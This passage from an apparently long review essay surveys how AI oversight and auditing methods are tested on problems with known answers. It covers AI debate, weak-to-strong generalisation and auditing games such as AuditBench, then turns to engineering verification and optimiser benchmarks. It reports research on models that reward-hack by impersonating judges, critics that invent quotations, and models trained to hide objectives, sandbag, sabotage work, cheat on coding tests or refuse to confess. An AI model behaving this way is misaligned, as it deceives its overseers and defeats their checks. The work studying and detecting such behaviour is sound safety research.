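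Debate corrected many mistaken beliefs, but the final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The human experiments had about 100 participants each, and a group of 100 people guessing at random would score at least 57.6% about 7% of the time. A weighted vote among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

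Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which may be chance. Both models already knew most of the answers, which limited how much debate could help.

Engels and colleagues compared a wider range of AI judges. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating them. Two other question sets gave similar results, and on a fourth, neither the judge's ability nor the debater's made much difference. Each set had only 20 questions. A more capable judge would probably also do better without a debate, so these results don't measure how much debate helps. The researchers estimated from the fitted ratings that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time against a system 400 Elo points above the judge in general ability.

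### Training against a weaker judge

These studies didn't train the debaters against the judge. Training adds the risk of overoptimisation, because the model can learn to exploit the judge's errors. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured overoptimisation on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and rewarded it when a weaker model, Flash Lite, judged its answers correct. In the debate version, the model also learned to play a critic, which received more reward when the judge rejected the answer. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

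Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the model's answers contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near that peak. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

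Comparing peaks understates the practical benefit, because a developer without the correct answers wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked and would probably train for too long. But the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, so slower learning may explain part of the delay in exploiting the judge.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every time, so the researchers limited each one to 50 to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations. A second reply from the model that had proposed the answer partly made up for the weaker judge. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, training raised accuracy, but the critic fooled the judge with spurious objections.

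Kenton and colleagues also instructed the model to give wrong answers, but it stopped following this instruction during training. They consider this a milder test than one using a model that learned to misbehave in earlier training.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Developers can also train a strong model on a weak supervisor's flawed labels and hope that it outperforms the supervisor, a result researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation. To test for it, researchers use a small model to label questions with known answers, train a larger model on those labels, and compare it with a copy trained on the correct answers. In early experiments with language models, the larger model typically closed about half of the performance gap between the small model and that copy.

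Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive such gains mathematically. One of their models is ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. We can see the effect in a simplified case. Suppose the correct output is a weighted sum of independent inputs, each with variance 1, and the true weights are $\beta$. The teacher has learned the weights $\beta + e$, where $e$ is random error with mean zero. The student trains on unlimited examples labelled by the teacher, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$. It learns $c(\beta + e)$, where $c = 1/(1+\lambda)$. If $B$ is the sum of the squared true weights and $V$ is the expected sum of the squared errors, the student's expected squared error is

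$$(1-c)^2 B + c^2 V .$$

The teacher's error is $V$. The student does best by keeping a fraction $c = B/(B+V)$ of each weight, which gives an error of $BV/(B+V)$, always less than $V$. For $B = 1$ and $V = 0.5$, the student keeps two thirds of each weight and reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.33.

This student has no information that the teacher lacks. It outperforms the teacher because shrinking the weights reduces random error by more than it increases distortion. If the teacher had already applied the best penalty, shrinking the weights again would make the result worse.

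Moniri and Hassani describe two other mechanisms. A student can benefit from a penalty that suits the true weights better than the teacher's does. In a nonlinear model, it can also learn easy features from the teacher while using its own earlier training to learn harder ones that the teacher can't represent. Only this last mechanism matches the hope that a strong model will apply knowledge its supervisors lack. A gain in accuracy alone doesn't show which mechanism produced it. If human supervisors consistently prefer a certain kind of wrong answer, a strong model can also learn that preference from their labels.

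### Questions without an answer key

Tests with withheld answers exclude questions that nobody can settle, such as disputes about values or the long-term effects of a policy. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones when there is no objective answer. Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that debate will help on such questions. An oversight method may succeed on settled questions because of features that unsettled ones lack, such as a quotation or calculation that ends the argument.

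Machine-checked proofs could supply answers to much harder questions, at least in mathematics and software. Proof checkers such as Lean verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. An experimenter could choose a statement with a checked proof, withhold the proof, and ask a judge to decide after a debate whether the statement is true. Neither the judge nor the experimenter would have to understand the proof. The experimenter would also need false statements, each with a checked proof of its negation, because changing a number in a theorem doesn't always make it false.

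None of the debate experiments described here used such proofs. Kenton and colleagues checked only final answers against an answer key, so a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning counted as correct.

Checking a proof in Lean establishes its correctness only relative to the formal statement and whatever the proof depends on, as *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) explains. The software can also have bugs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes one, since fixed, that let a Lean command report success without a properly checked theorem. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

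Making sure that the formal statement means the same as the original question is harder. For *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level theorems in computer science, GPT-5.5 writes the formal statements. A separate call to GPT-5.5 translates each one back into ordinary language without seeing the original. Three GPT-5.5 jurors and three Opus 4.8 jurors then compare the translation with the original, and also look for ways to satisfy the formal statement trivially. A statement passes each check only if at least two jurors from each model family approve it. An oversight test built on these theorems would still depend on language models' judgement for its known answers.

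## Auditing methods tested on models with implanted behaviours

Oversight methods such as debate help a judge check one answer at a time. In an alignment audit, researchers search a whole model for hidden or unintended behaviour, often before its release. An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because the model may be harmless or the auditors may have missed a problem. To measure how often auditors miss problems, researchers train a known behaviour into a model, give the model to auditors without revealing the behaviour, and record whether they name it.

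### The first auditing games

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit the errors of reward models by doing whatever those models overrate, and to conceal this aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what it was trained to do. Three of them discovered the aim, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were among the tools that helped.

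People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the teams with a language-model agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent won 13% of the time and often fixated on its first hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had used this same game to develop the agent, so both figures may be too favourable. Interpretability tools and training-data search were key to winning, but an outside auditor may not have access to either.

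The designers of another auditing game trained models to underperform deliberately on tests. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of ten detection methods reliably identified these models.

### AuditBench

A game with one or two models can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation. Others appear only in particular contexts. For example, some models favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. All the models are versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

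The researchers implanted every behaviour in two ways. They trained half the models on demonstrations, mixing 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which PRISM-4 had displayed the behaviour. Many of these models admitted their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to confess, using a weaker method for some and a stronger one for others. In a summary of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the stronger method cut confessions from about 51% to 2% of test prompts for document-trained models, and from 9% to 1% for demonstration-trained ones. All 56 models still displayed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama.

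The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questions the target, keeps notes and finishes with up to ten guesses. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads the true description and decides whether any guess matches it. With 13 tool configurations and 16 runs per model and configuration, the full comparison takes 11,648 audits. The agent could always use plain chat, and most configurations added one tool:

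| Addition to plain chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion | The target continues raw text, outside any chat | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | The target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | The target continues a reply that someone else began | 51.6% |
| The same three without automation | The agent has to write each prompt itself | 34.5–35.0% |
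| Petri summaries | The agent reads reports from a separate red-teaming program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Shifts the target's activations in a direction linked to honesty | 22.3% |

In the automated versions, another language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and returns all the results. SAEs helped the agent little on any group of models.

Individual tools still made a large difference for some behaviours. One document-trained model expressed scepticism about laws to regulate AI. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, 8 with SAEs and 15 with automated text completion. The SAEs helped by revealing features about AI governance.

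### Good evidence, poorly used

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without the agent. A language model that knew the implanted behaviour read each tool's output and judged whether it would help an auditor. Some tools did well on this test but did not improve the agent's results, a discrepancy the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent sometimes ignored the tool, and never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted it. With Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the target roughly a third as often as without them, and in half of these runs it used its questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering made models report faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

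The agent also had to think of the right hypothesis, whereas the judge only had to recognise evidence for a behaviour it already knew. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that produced only the expected test results. The SAE correctly listed features about competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. The gap therefore depends on the auditor as well as the tool, and a more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might narrow it.

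### Traces of the implanting

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession. On models trained on demonstrations, with the stronger training, it succeeded in 22.2% of runs, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

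Automated text completion was the best tool but had the most uneven results. It reached 86.6% on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession and 82.6% on those with the stronger. Its overall rate was 58.0% and the four groups of models are equal in size, so it averaged only about 31% on the demonstration-trained models. This is probably because the document-trained models had learned from thousands of texts about PRISM-4's behaviour and may reproduce such material when continuing raw text. A fault that developed by accident would probably not have thousands of texts written about it. Part of the 58.0% therefore measures how well the tool recovers traces of the implanting.

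Interpretability tools can benefit from such traces too. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 models before and after a behaviour was implanted in each. The differences revealed the subject of the training even when the models were processing unrelated text. The paper concludes that these traces are artificially strong compared with those left by realistic training on varied data.

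The groups in AuditBench may also differ in how strongly they display their behaviours, which would make some easier to audit with any tool. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to implant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often whichever method was used. They then tested activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles' accuracy still varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of the methods changed from quirk to quirk.

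In their most realistic method of implanting a quirk, the researchers altered some of the data in a model's original training. Activation oracles identified the quirk in only 10.8% of tests on these models, compared with 41.1% across all seven methods. The figure was 6.0% when a fresh model had picked up the quirk by imitating one trained on preference comparisons. A tool's score therefore depends on how a behaviour was implanted as well as on the behaviour itself, though the percentages may not apply to models larger than those tested, which had only about a billion parameters.

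Implanting a behaviour can damage the model, so it does not always make a test easier. *Pando* (2026) tests whether an auditor can work out a hidden rule, such as when to buy a car, from a model's yes-or-no answers. The paper argues that tools which struggle in this simple setting are unlikely to succeed in real audits, much as Recht argues about linear control problems. But Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that *Pando*'s training had degraded the models' conversation and reasoning. They retrained 80 of the models by a gentler method. The logit lens, an interpretability tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words, tended to improve most on the models that recovered the most general ability.

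Some failures on *Pando* may therefore be due to damaged models rather than weak tools. This evidence is only a correlation, and the pattern was inconsistent in 163 medical models that Wang and colleagues trained to show biases about patients. A similar tool revealed more about racial bias in models that kept more medical knowledge, but less about gender bias in models that kept more conversational ability.

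One commenter on the *AuditBench* announcement was surprised that training against confession, which targets what a model says, hurt tools that read the model's activations as much as tools that rely on its outputs. The commenter took this as substantial evidence against using activation-reading tools for audits. Another replied that it counts only against the current tools. The second reading is safer, especially since interpretability was key to winning the auditing game run by Marks and colleagues. Still, the traces that narrow training leaves in a model should, if anything, have helped these tools, which makes their weak results harder to dismiss.

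### Behaviours missing from the answer key

Sheshadri and colleagues searched 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviours they had not meant to train into their models. In about 20% of the transcripts, the target model finished its answer and then invented a reply from the user. Nearly all these cases came from models with the stronger training against confession. This happened because about 11% of the training examples mistakenly had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer.

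The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the rate of flagged responses fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false alarms. Checks on three retrained models still found side effects, including invented facts and off-topic remarks. The original Llama may also have had concerning behaviours. An auditor who reported any of these behaviours would be right but get no credit, because the answer key lists only the implanted behaviour.

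### A language model as judge

Scoring also depends on Claude Sonnet 4.5's judgement of whether a guess is close enough. Its instructions rule out vague answers, but some cases are debatable. For example, the agent mistook one model's increasing peppiness over a conversation for sycophancy, which counted as a failure. The judge, the auditor and the models that generated the training data all belong to the Claude family, so they may describe behaviours in similar terms, which could make matches more likely than with a human auditor. If such errors affect every tool equally, they change the success rates but not the ranking of the tools.

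*Pando* avoids this problem by having its auditors predict the target's decisions on new inputs, so a program can count the correct predictions. This works for a yes-or-no rule, but a behaviour such as flattery can't be scored as simply.

The rules of AuditBench also make its success rates hard to apply to a real audit. The agent knows that its target has an implanted behaviour, and one correct guess out of ten counts as a success. A developer who received the ten guesses would still have to find out which was right, and a real model may have no hidden behaviour to find.

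Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did test for false alarms. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two benign models. A human auditor, working from about 2,100 automated test conversations per model, classified all five correctly within two hours. The auditor put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each benign model. Random guessing would classify all five correctly one time in 32. This was an easy case, however, because the saboteurs were not trained to hide their behaviour.

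Without human help, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. As in AuditBench, it collected good evidence but failed to use it. Its reports on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The human found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

### Other models and unplanned behaviours

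Sheshadri and colleagues accept that results from one kind of implanted model often don't carry over to another. They respond by testing every tool on many kinds, since nobody knows which most resembles future AI systems. They also released their models, training data and code, so others can check the results or try new methods. *WaXup* (2026), for example, uses a second set of 56 AuditBench models, built from the smaller Qwen3-14B, to test a method for making models describe their own behaviour.

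Shenoy and colleagues used the main set to test a similar idea. They took nearly 600 models with known implanted behaviours and trained a single add-on that makes any of them describe its own behaviour. In their experiments, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time with the add-on, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. The size of this lead is uncertain, because the best tool in AuditBench's own current results reaches 58.0%.

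The add-on was less effective on a copy of the model from Marks and colleagues' auditing game, which has 52 separate behaviours that serve a hidden aim. The copy's answers disclosed 16 of these behaviours with the add-on and 2 without it, but never the aim itself.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested two AuditBench behaviours in a situation closer to a real audit, where the model already has the behaviour before anyone trains the add-on. When they introduced the behaviour after training the add-on, the model described it in 22% and 26% of its answers. When the behaviour was there from the start, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. Without the add-on, the models never described either behaviour, so the method still helped when the behaviour came first, but much less.

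Auditors have also found behaviours that nobody implanted. Anthropic built a red-teaming agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. It first tested the agent on models with implanted behaviours, and the agent found 7 out of 10. Anthropic then used it on Claude 4, where it found several unplanned behaviours, including a tendency for conversations to drift into expressions of "spiritual bliss". Nobody had a complete list of Claude 4's unplanned behaviours, so Anthropic couldn't calculate what share the agent had found.

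## When verdicts on solvable problems held elsewhere and when they did not

Engineers who simulate heat, air flow or plasma distinguish verification from validation. Roache (1998) describes verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations". Verification is a mathematical exercise that needs no experiment, while validation compares the simulation with measurements of the real system. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) divides verification into checking whether the code implements the intended algorithm and checking how accurately the algorithm solves the equations in a particular case.

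### Manufactured solutions

Suppose a program calculates the steady temperature $u$ along a rod from the heat $f$ supplied at each point, using the equation $-u'' = f$. To verify it, we need a case with a known solution. *Code-Verification Techniques for Hypersonic Reacting Flows in Thermochemical Nonequilibrium* (2020) notes that exact solutions cover only a small part of what such programs have to handle. In the method of manufactured solutions, the tester therefore chooses a solution first and then works out which $f$ would produce it, much like in converse optimality.

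Take $u = \sin(\pi x)$ on a rod from 0 to 1, with both ends at temperature zero. Differentiating twice gives $u'' = -\pi^2 \sin(\pi x)$, so $f = \pi^2 \sin(\pi x)$. The program receives $f$ and the end temperatures, but not $u$. A standard solver places points along the rod at a spacing of $h$ and looks for values $U$ that satisfy

$$\frac{-U(x-h) + 2U(x) - U(x+h)}{h^2} = f(x) .$$

Because $\sin(\pi(x-h)) + \sin(\pi(x+h)) = 2\cos(\pi h)\sin(\pi x)$, the solution of these equations is also a sine curve, but slightly too tall:

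$$U(x) = \left(\frac{\pi h/2}{\sin(\pi h/2)}\right)^2 \sin(\pi x) .$$

The largest error is at the middle of the rod and is approximately $\pi^2 h^2/12$. The solver is "second-order", meaning that its error shrinks with the square of the spacing, so halving the spacing should divide the error by four:

| Spacing | Largest error | Reduction from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.05303 | |
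| 1/8 | 0.01295 | 4.09 times |
| 1/16 | 0.00322 | 4.02 times |
| 1/32 | 0.00080 | 4.01 times |

Suppose a bug makes the program read $f$ one point too far to the right. At a spacing of 1/32, the error is about 0.02, which is easy to overlook on a graph. But halving the spacing now only halves the error, which reveals the bug. *Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2016), which tests a plasma simulator, calls this kind of check the most rigorous.

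Correct code can still deviate from the expected rate of convergence. *OpenSBLI* (2016) tested six solvers, of order 2 to 12. Halving the grid spacing should divide the twelfth-order solver's error by 4,096, but its results deviated from this rate, probably because the error had reached the limit of the computer's precision.

A manufactured solution doesn't have to be physically realistic, but it must be complex enough to exercise the whole program, as *A High Order Stabilized Solver for the Volume Averaged Navier-Stokes Equations* (2022) explains. The sine curve is zero at both ends, so a program that always set the end temperatures to zero would pass. Choosing $u = \sin(\pi x) + x$ would expose this fault, because $f$ stays the same but the right-hand end now has a temperature of 1. Neither test can show whether the equation describes a real rod, which may also lose heat through its sides.

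### Simulation-based calibration

Bayesian software has a similar test. Such software combines data with prior assumptions and returns a "posterior" distribution, which describes how plausible each value of an unknown quantity is. The exact posterior is known only for simple models. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, avoid the need for it:

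1. Draw a true value at random from the prior.
2. Simulate data using that value.
3. Ask the software for, say, 99 random draws from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the draws are below the true value.

After many repetitions, every count from 0 to 99 should be about equally common. The counts cluster near 0 and 99 if the software's posteriors are too narrow, and in the middle if they are too wide.

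A single trial can be misleading, as an example adapted from Talts and colleagues shows. Suppose the true value is 0, the measurement is 2.1, and both the prior and the measurement noise have a variance of 1. Correct software returns an estimate of 1.05 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so the true value is about 1.5 standard deviations away. A faulty version that sets both variances to 10 returns the same estimate with a standard deviation of 2.24. This puts the true value about half a standard deviation away, so the faulty version looks better.

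This procedure checks the computation but not the model's assumptions. The claim that an algorithm's success on solvable problems will carry over to harder ones needs evidence more like validation, with results measured on both kinds of problem. Researchers have taken such measurements for theories of reinforcement learning and for the optimiser Adam.

### BRIDGE

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, asked which theoretical measure of difficulty predicts how deep reinforcement learning performs. Calculating these measures requires a complete table of the problem, which nobody had for most popular benchmarks, so they wrote a program that lists every state. They built tables for 155 deterministic problems: 67 Atari games, 55 levels of the video-game benchmark Procgen and 33 MiniGrid mazes. They shortened some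 problems to keep the tables manageable, so episodes last 10 to 200 steps.

They then trained PPO and DQN on each problem and recorded how many steps each algorithm took to find the exact optimum. Within five million steps, PPO found it in 95 problems and DQN in 117. The table gives the rank correlation between each theoretical estimate and the number of steps taken, for the problems that the algorithm solved:

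| Basis of the estimate | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Number of possible action sequences | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Number of states and actions | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Time for random play to try everything | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| How far ahead rewards matter | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Steps taken by the other algorithm | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The researchers devised the effective horizon after finding an unexpected pattern in the tables. In about two thirds of the problems, a player can act optimally by always picking the action that would bring the most reward on average if every later action were random. PPO solved 80 of the 104 problems with this property and only 15 of the other 51.

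In the deep sea grid, the property holds with ten rows but not with twenty. The player earns the reward of 1 only by moving right every time. With ten rows, a player who moves right first and then moves at random reaches the reward once in 512 tries on average. That chance is worth about 0.002, more than the 0.001 penalty for the first move, so moving right correctly looks better. With twenty rows, the chance is worth only about 0.000002 and the penalty is 0.0005, so moving left looks better and the player never finds the reward.

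To cover harder cases, imagine an algorithm that tries every sequence of $k$ actions, finishes each one with random play $m$ times, and keeps the first action of the best sequence. It repeats this for each of the $T$ steps in an episode. With $A$ actions to choose from, it needs

$$T^2 A^k m = T^2 A^H \text{ steps, where } H = k + \log_A m .$$

The effective horizon is the smallest $H$ that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding the optimal policy. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, $H$ is at most 10.2. This gives an estimate of about 180 million training steps, compared with $10^{25}$ in the worst case. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million, so the estimate was more than 100 times too high. Across the data set, the estimate was typically wrong by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN. The measure is better at ranking problems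 than at predicting training time.

The correlations may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers developed the measure after noticing a pattern in the same 155 problems. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) later provided a more independent test by adding chance to the problems, repeating the player's previous action 25% of the time. The original algorithm then solved only 26 of the 155. A new version, SQIRL, which uses a neural network to generalise between states, solved 69, compared with 76 for DQN and 96 for PPO. SQIRL solved no problem that both DQN and PPO failed to solve. The number of steps it needed had a correlation of 0.83 with PPO's and 0.56 with DQN's, while the correlation between PPO and DQN was 0.48. On six full-length Atari games, SQIRL beat both algorithms in three and lost to both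 in two.

This supports the idea that PPO and DQN succeed for the same reason as SQIRL, although the researchers had to tune SQIRL separately for each problem, and the underlying problems were mostly the same as before.

Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, got a less favourable result on new problems. They gave DQN either an image of the current state or a list of numbers describing it, without changing the underlying table. They then fitted formulas to predict DQN's regret from the effective horizon and two other measures calculated from the table. A single formula for all the problems explained only 9% of the variation in regret. Separate formulas explained 60% for lists of numbers and 30% for images.

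The single formula failed partly because it allowed images only one fixed effect, but images increased DQN's regret on simple grids and reduced it on versions of Freeway and Breakout. Separate formulas for each type of problem explained between 42% and 96% of the variation. These figures measure how well the formulas fit existing results, not how well they would predict new ones. On Freeway, the only factor with a significant effect was whether DQN saw an image or numbers. A table can't capture this factor because it treats every state as a separate entry, regardless of how the state looks to the learner.

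Robot arms move continuously, so a finite table can't describe them. Some researchers estimate a task's difficulty by running neural networks with random weights and measuring how much the weights affect the reward. Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra tested two such measures in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (2026), using tasks whose order of difficulty they already knew. One measure rated an arm with two joints as easier to control than an arm with one. The other rated tasks that reward only reaching the target as easier than tasks that also reward getting closer. Both ratings contradict control theory or the usual results of training.

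### The linear problem that Adam failed

Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the slope of the error with respect to that weight. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam also divide each change by the typical size of that weight's past gradients, so a weight with small gradients can change as fast as one with large gradients.

*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) presents the linear problem that Recht, a co-author, later used to illustrate his Linearization Principle. The task is to label examples +1 or −1. The first feature of every example equals its label, and the next two always equal 1. Each example also has features that no other example has. There is one such feature if the label is +1 and five if it is −1. These features can help a learner memorise the training data but are useless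 for new examples.

When training starts from zero, the adaptive methods end up with weights of equal size, because dividing by past gradients leaves only their signs. With 60 positive and 40 negative training examples, the solutions are:

| | Gradient descent | Adaptive methods |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the feature that equals the label | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Weight of each constant feature | 0.01 | 0.25 |
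| Weight of a feature unique to a positive example | 0.008 | 0.25 |
| Weight of a feature unique to a negative example | −0.012 | −0.25 |
| Output for a new positive example | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Output for a new negative example | −0.94 | 0.25 |

Both solutions fit the training data perfectly. But the adaptive methods label every new example positive, because the two constant features outweigh the one that matters.

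Wilson and colleagues checked this verdict on neural networks. In four experiments, one on images and three on language, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of data, did better than Adam on new data. They concluded that adaptive methods had no advantage for machine learning and said they didn't know why Adam was so popular.

Agarwal, Anil and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling Adaptive Gradient Methods from Learning Rates*, repeated the experiments. One no longer ran. In the others, lower scores are better:

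| Task | SGD, 2017 | Adam, 2017 | SGD, 2020 | Adam, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising small images (error) | 7.65% | 9.78% | 7.76% | 9.90% |
| Predicting letters in *War and Peace* (loss) | 1.212 | 1.229 | 1.230 | 1.213 |
| Parsing sentences (perplexity) | 5.09 | 5.35 | 5.53 | 5.72 |

The image result held, but the result for *War and Peace* reversed, possibly because of changes in the software. Training the parser was unstable, and Agarwal and colleagues counted it as a failed replication, although SGD still beat Adam. They also ran two larger tasks. SGD was more accurate on ImageNet, a large set of photographs (75.4% against 73.0%), but Adam had a higher quality score on English–French translation (41.2 against 39.8).

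The linear problem therefore correctly predicted that Adam would do worse on images, although the gap was only about two percentage points. It was a poor guide for language models, where AdamW, a variant of Adam that shrinks the weights in a separate step, became the standard optimiser. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still describes it as the standard.

### What the linear problem left out

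Rare features are a distraction in the problem built by Wilson and colleagues, but they are all that matters in another linear problem, built by Agarwal and colleagues. Each example in the second problem has exactly one of $d$ features, so a learner has to see a feature before it can label examples that contain it. AdaGrad, an older adaptive method, learns each feature the first time it appears. SGD, whose step size shrinks during training, needs at least about $\sqrt{d}$ times as many steps to do as well, or roughly 100 times as many for 10,000 features.

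Language resembles this second problem more closely, because many words are rare. Suppose a language has 50,000 words and each word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. Each word outside the top 1,000 then makes up less than 0.01% of the text, but together they make up about a third of it. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) showed that gradient descent makes slow progress on such rare words and Adam does not. The same difference appeared in a linear model. When the researchers gave image data a similar mix of common and rare classes, SGD became slow there too.

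The failure to predict Adam's success was therefore not due to linearity. A linear model can favour either optimiser, depending on the data.

The problem Wilson and colleagues built also has only one layer of weights. In the translation network, Agarwal and colleagues found that AdaGrad took steps hundreds of times larger than SGD's in the layers that handle individual words. When they kept the direction of SGD's steps but used AdaGrad's step size for each layer, the translation score rose from 39.8 to 41.4, almost matching AdaGrad's 41.6. Much of AdaGrad's benefit in this network therefore came from its step size for each layer.

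The linear problem also differs from language model training in that it tests which of many perfect fits an optimiser finds. Language models usually see most of their training text only once, so memorising it is less of a concern than how quickly the error falls.

Researchers still disagree about how much each factor contributes. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) lists several other explanations, including unusually large random variation in the gradients. It also cites a finding that carefully tuned SGD can perform about as well as Adam when each step uses a small batch of data.

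### Optimisers in 2025 and 2026

Muon and SOAP are now strong competitors to AdamW, but plain SGD is not. Muon adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, so that the update is about equally strong in every direction. Developers have used it for large models such as Kimi K2. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that Muon leaves some of the weights to AdamW, and that SOAP in effect runs AdamW in a rotated set of coordinates.

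In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), SOAP and Muon consistently outperformed AdamW on models with billions of parameters trained on trillions of words or word fragments. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) reports losses of 2.847 for AdamW, 2.806 for Muon and 2.791 for SOAP on a model with 760 million parameters.

The size of a new optimiser's advantage depends on how researchers make the comparison. Several papers reported that newer optimisers train about twice as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tested 11 optimisers and found very different speed-ups. It points out that one earlier comparison used an unusually low learning rate for AdamW.

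Which optimizer wins can also depend on whether data or training time is limited. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), which used fairly small models, Muon won every main comparison when both optimizers had the same amount of data. When they had the same training time, Muon won on images but AdamW won on language, because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of the training time. AdamW was also the safer choice for someone who could try only one randomly chosen setting.

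### Conditions for transfer

These cases suggest three conditions for applying a verdict from a solvable problem to a harder one.

**The test contains the difficulty that matters.** The sine curve can't reveal a fault in how a program handles end temperatures, and a table can't show whether images will help or hinder a learner. It is often hard to know in advance which difficulty will matter. The experiments on rare classes show one way to find out. Researchers added the suspected difficulty to image data, where SGD normally does well, and checked whether SGD slowed down.

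A verdict on a solvable problem is more convincing when the methods were not tuned to the problem and the problem was not designed around the methods. SQIRL's results are less convincing because its settings were chosen separately for each problem. Wilson and colleagues instead designed their problem to make adaptive methods fail, which also weakens the verdict. A solvable problem is also a poor guide if a method needs different settings on it than on other tasks, as random search did when it moved from walking tasks to LQR.

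**Someone has compared the test's ranking of methods with their ranking on the target problem.** Comparing more methods can give stronger evidence, because an uninformative test would pick the better of two methods half the time but would put five in the right order only once in 120 tries. BRIDGE's comparison is strong because it covers many problems, and SynthSAEBench's agreement with real models is further evidence for that benchmark.

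A single comparison may not be enough, as the reversed result for *War and Peace* shows. It may also become outdated as the target changes. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* reports that AdamW's results deteriorate with very large batches (up to 100 million words or word fragments per training step), while Muon and SOAP remain stable. A ranking of these optimizers on language models with small batches may therefore be wrong for the same models with large ones.
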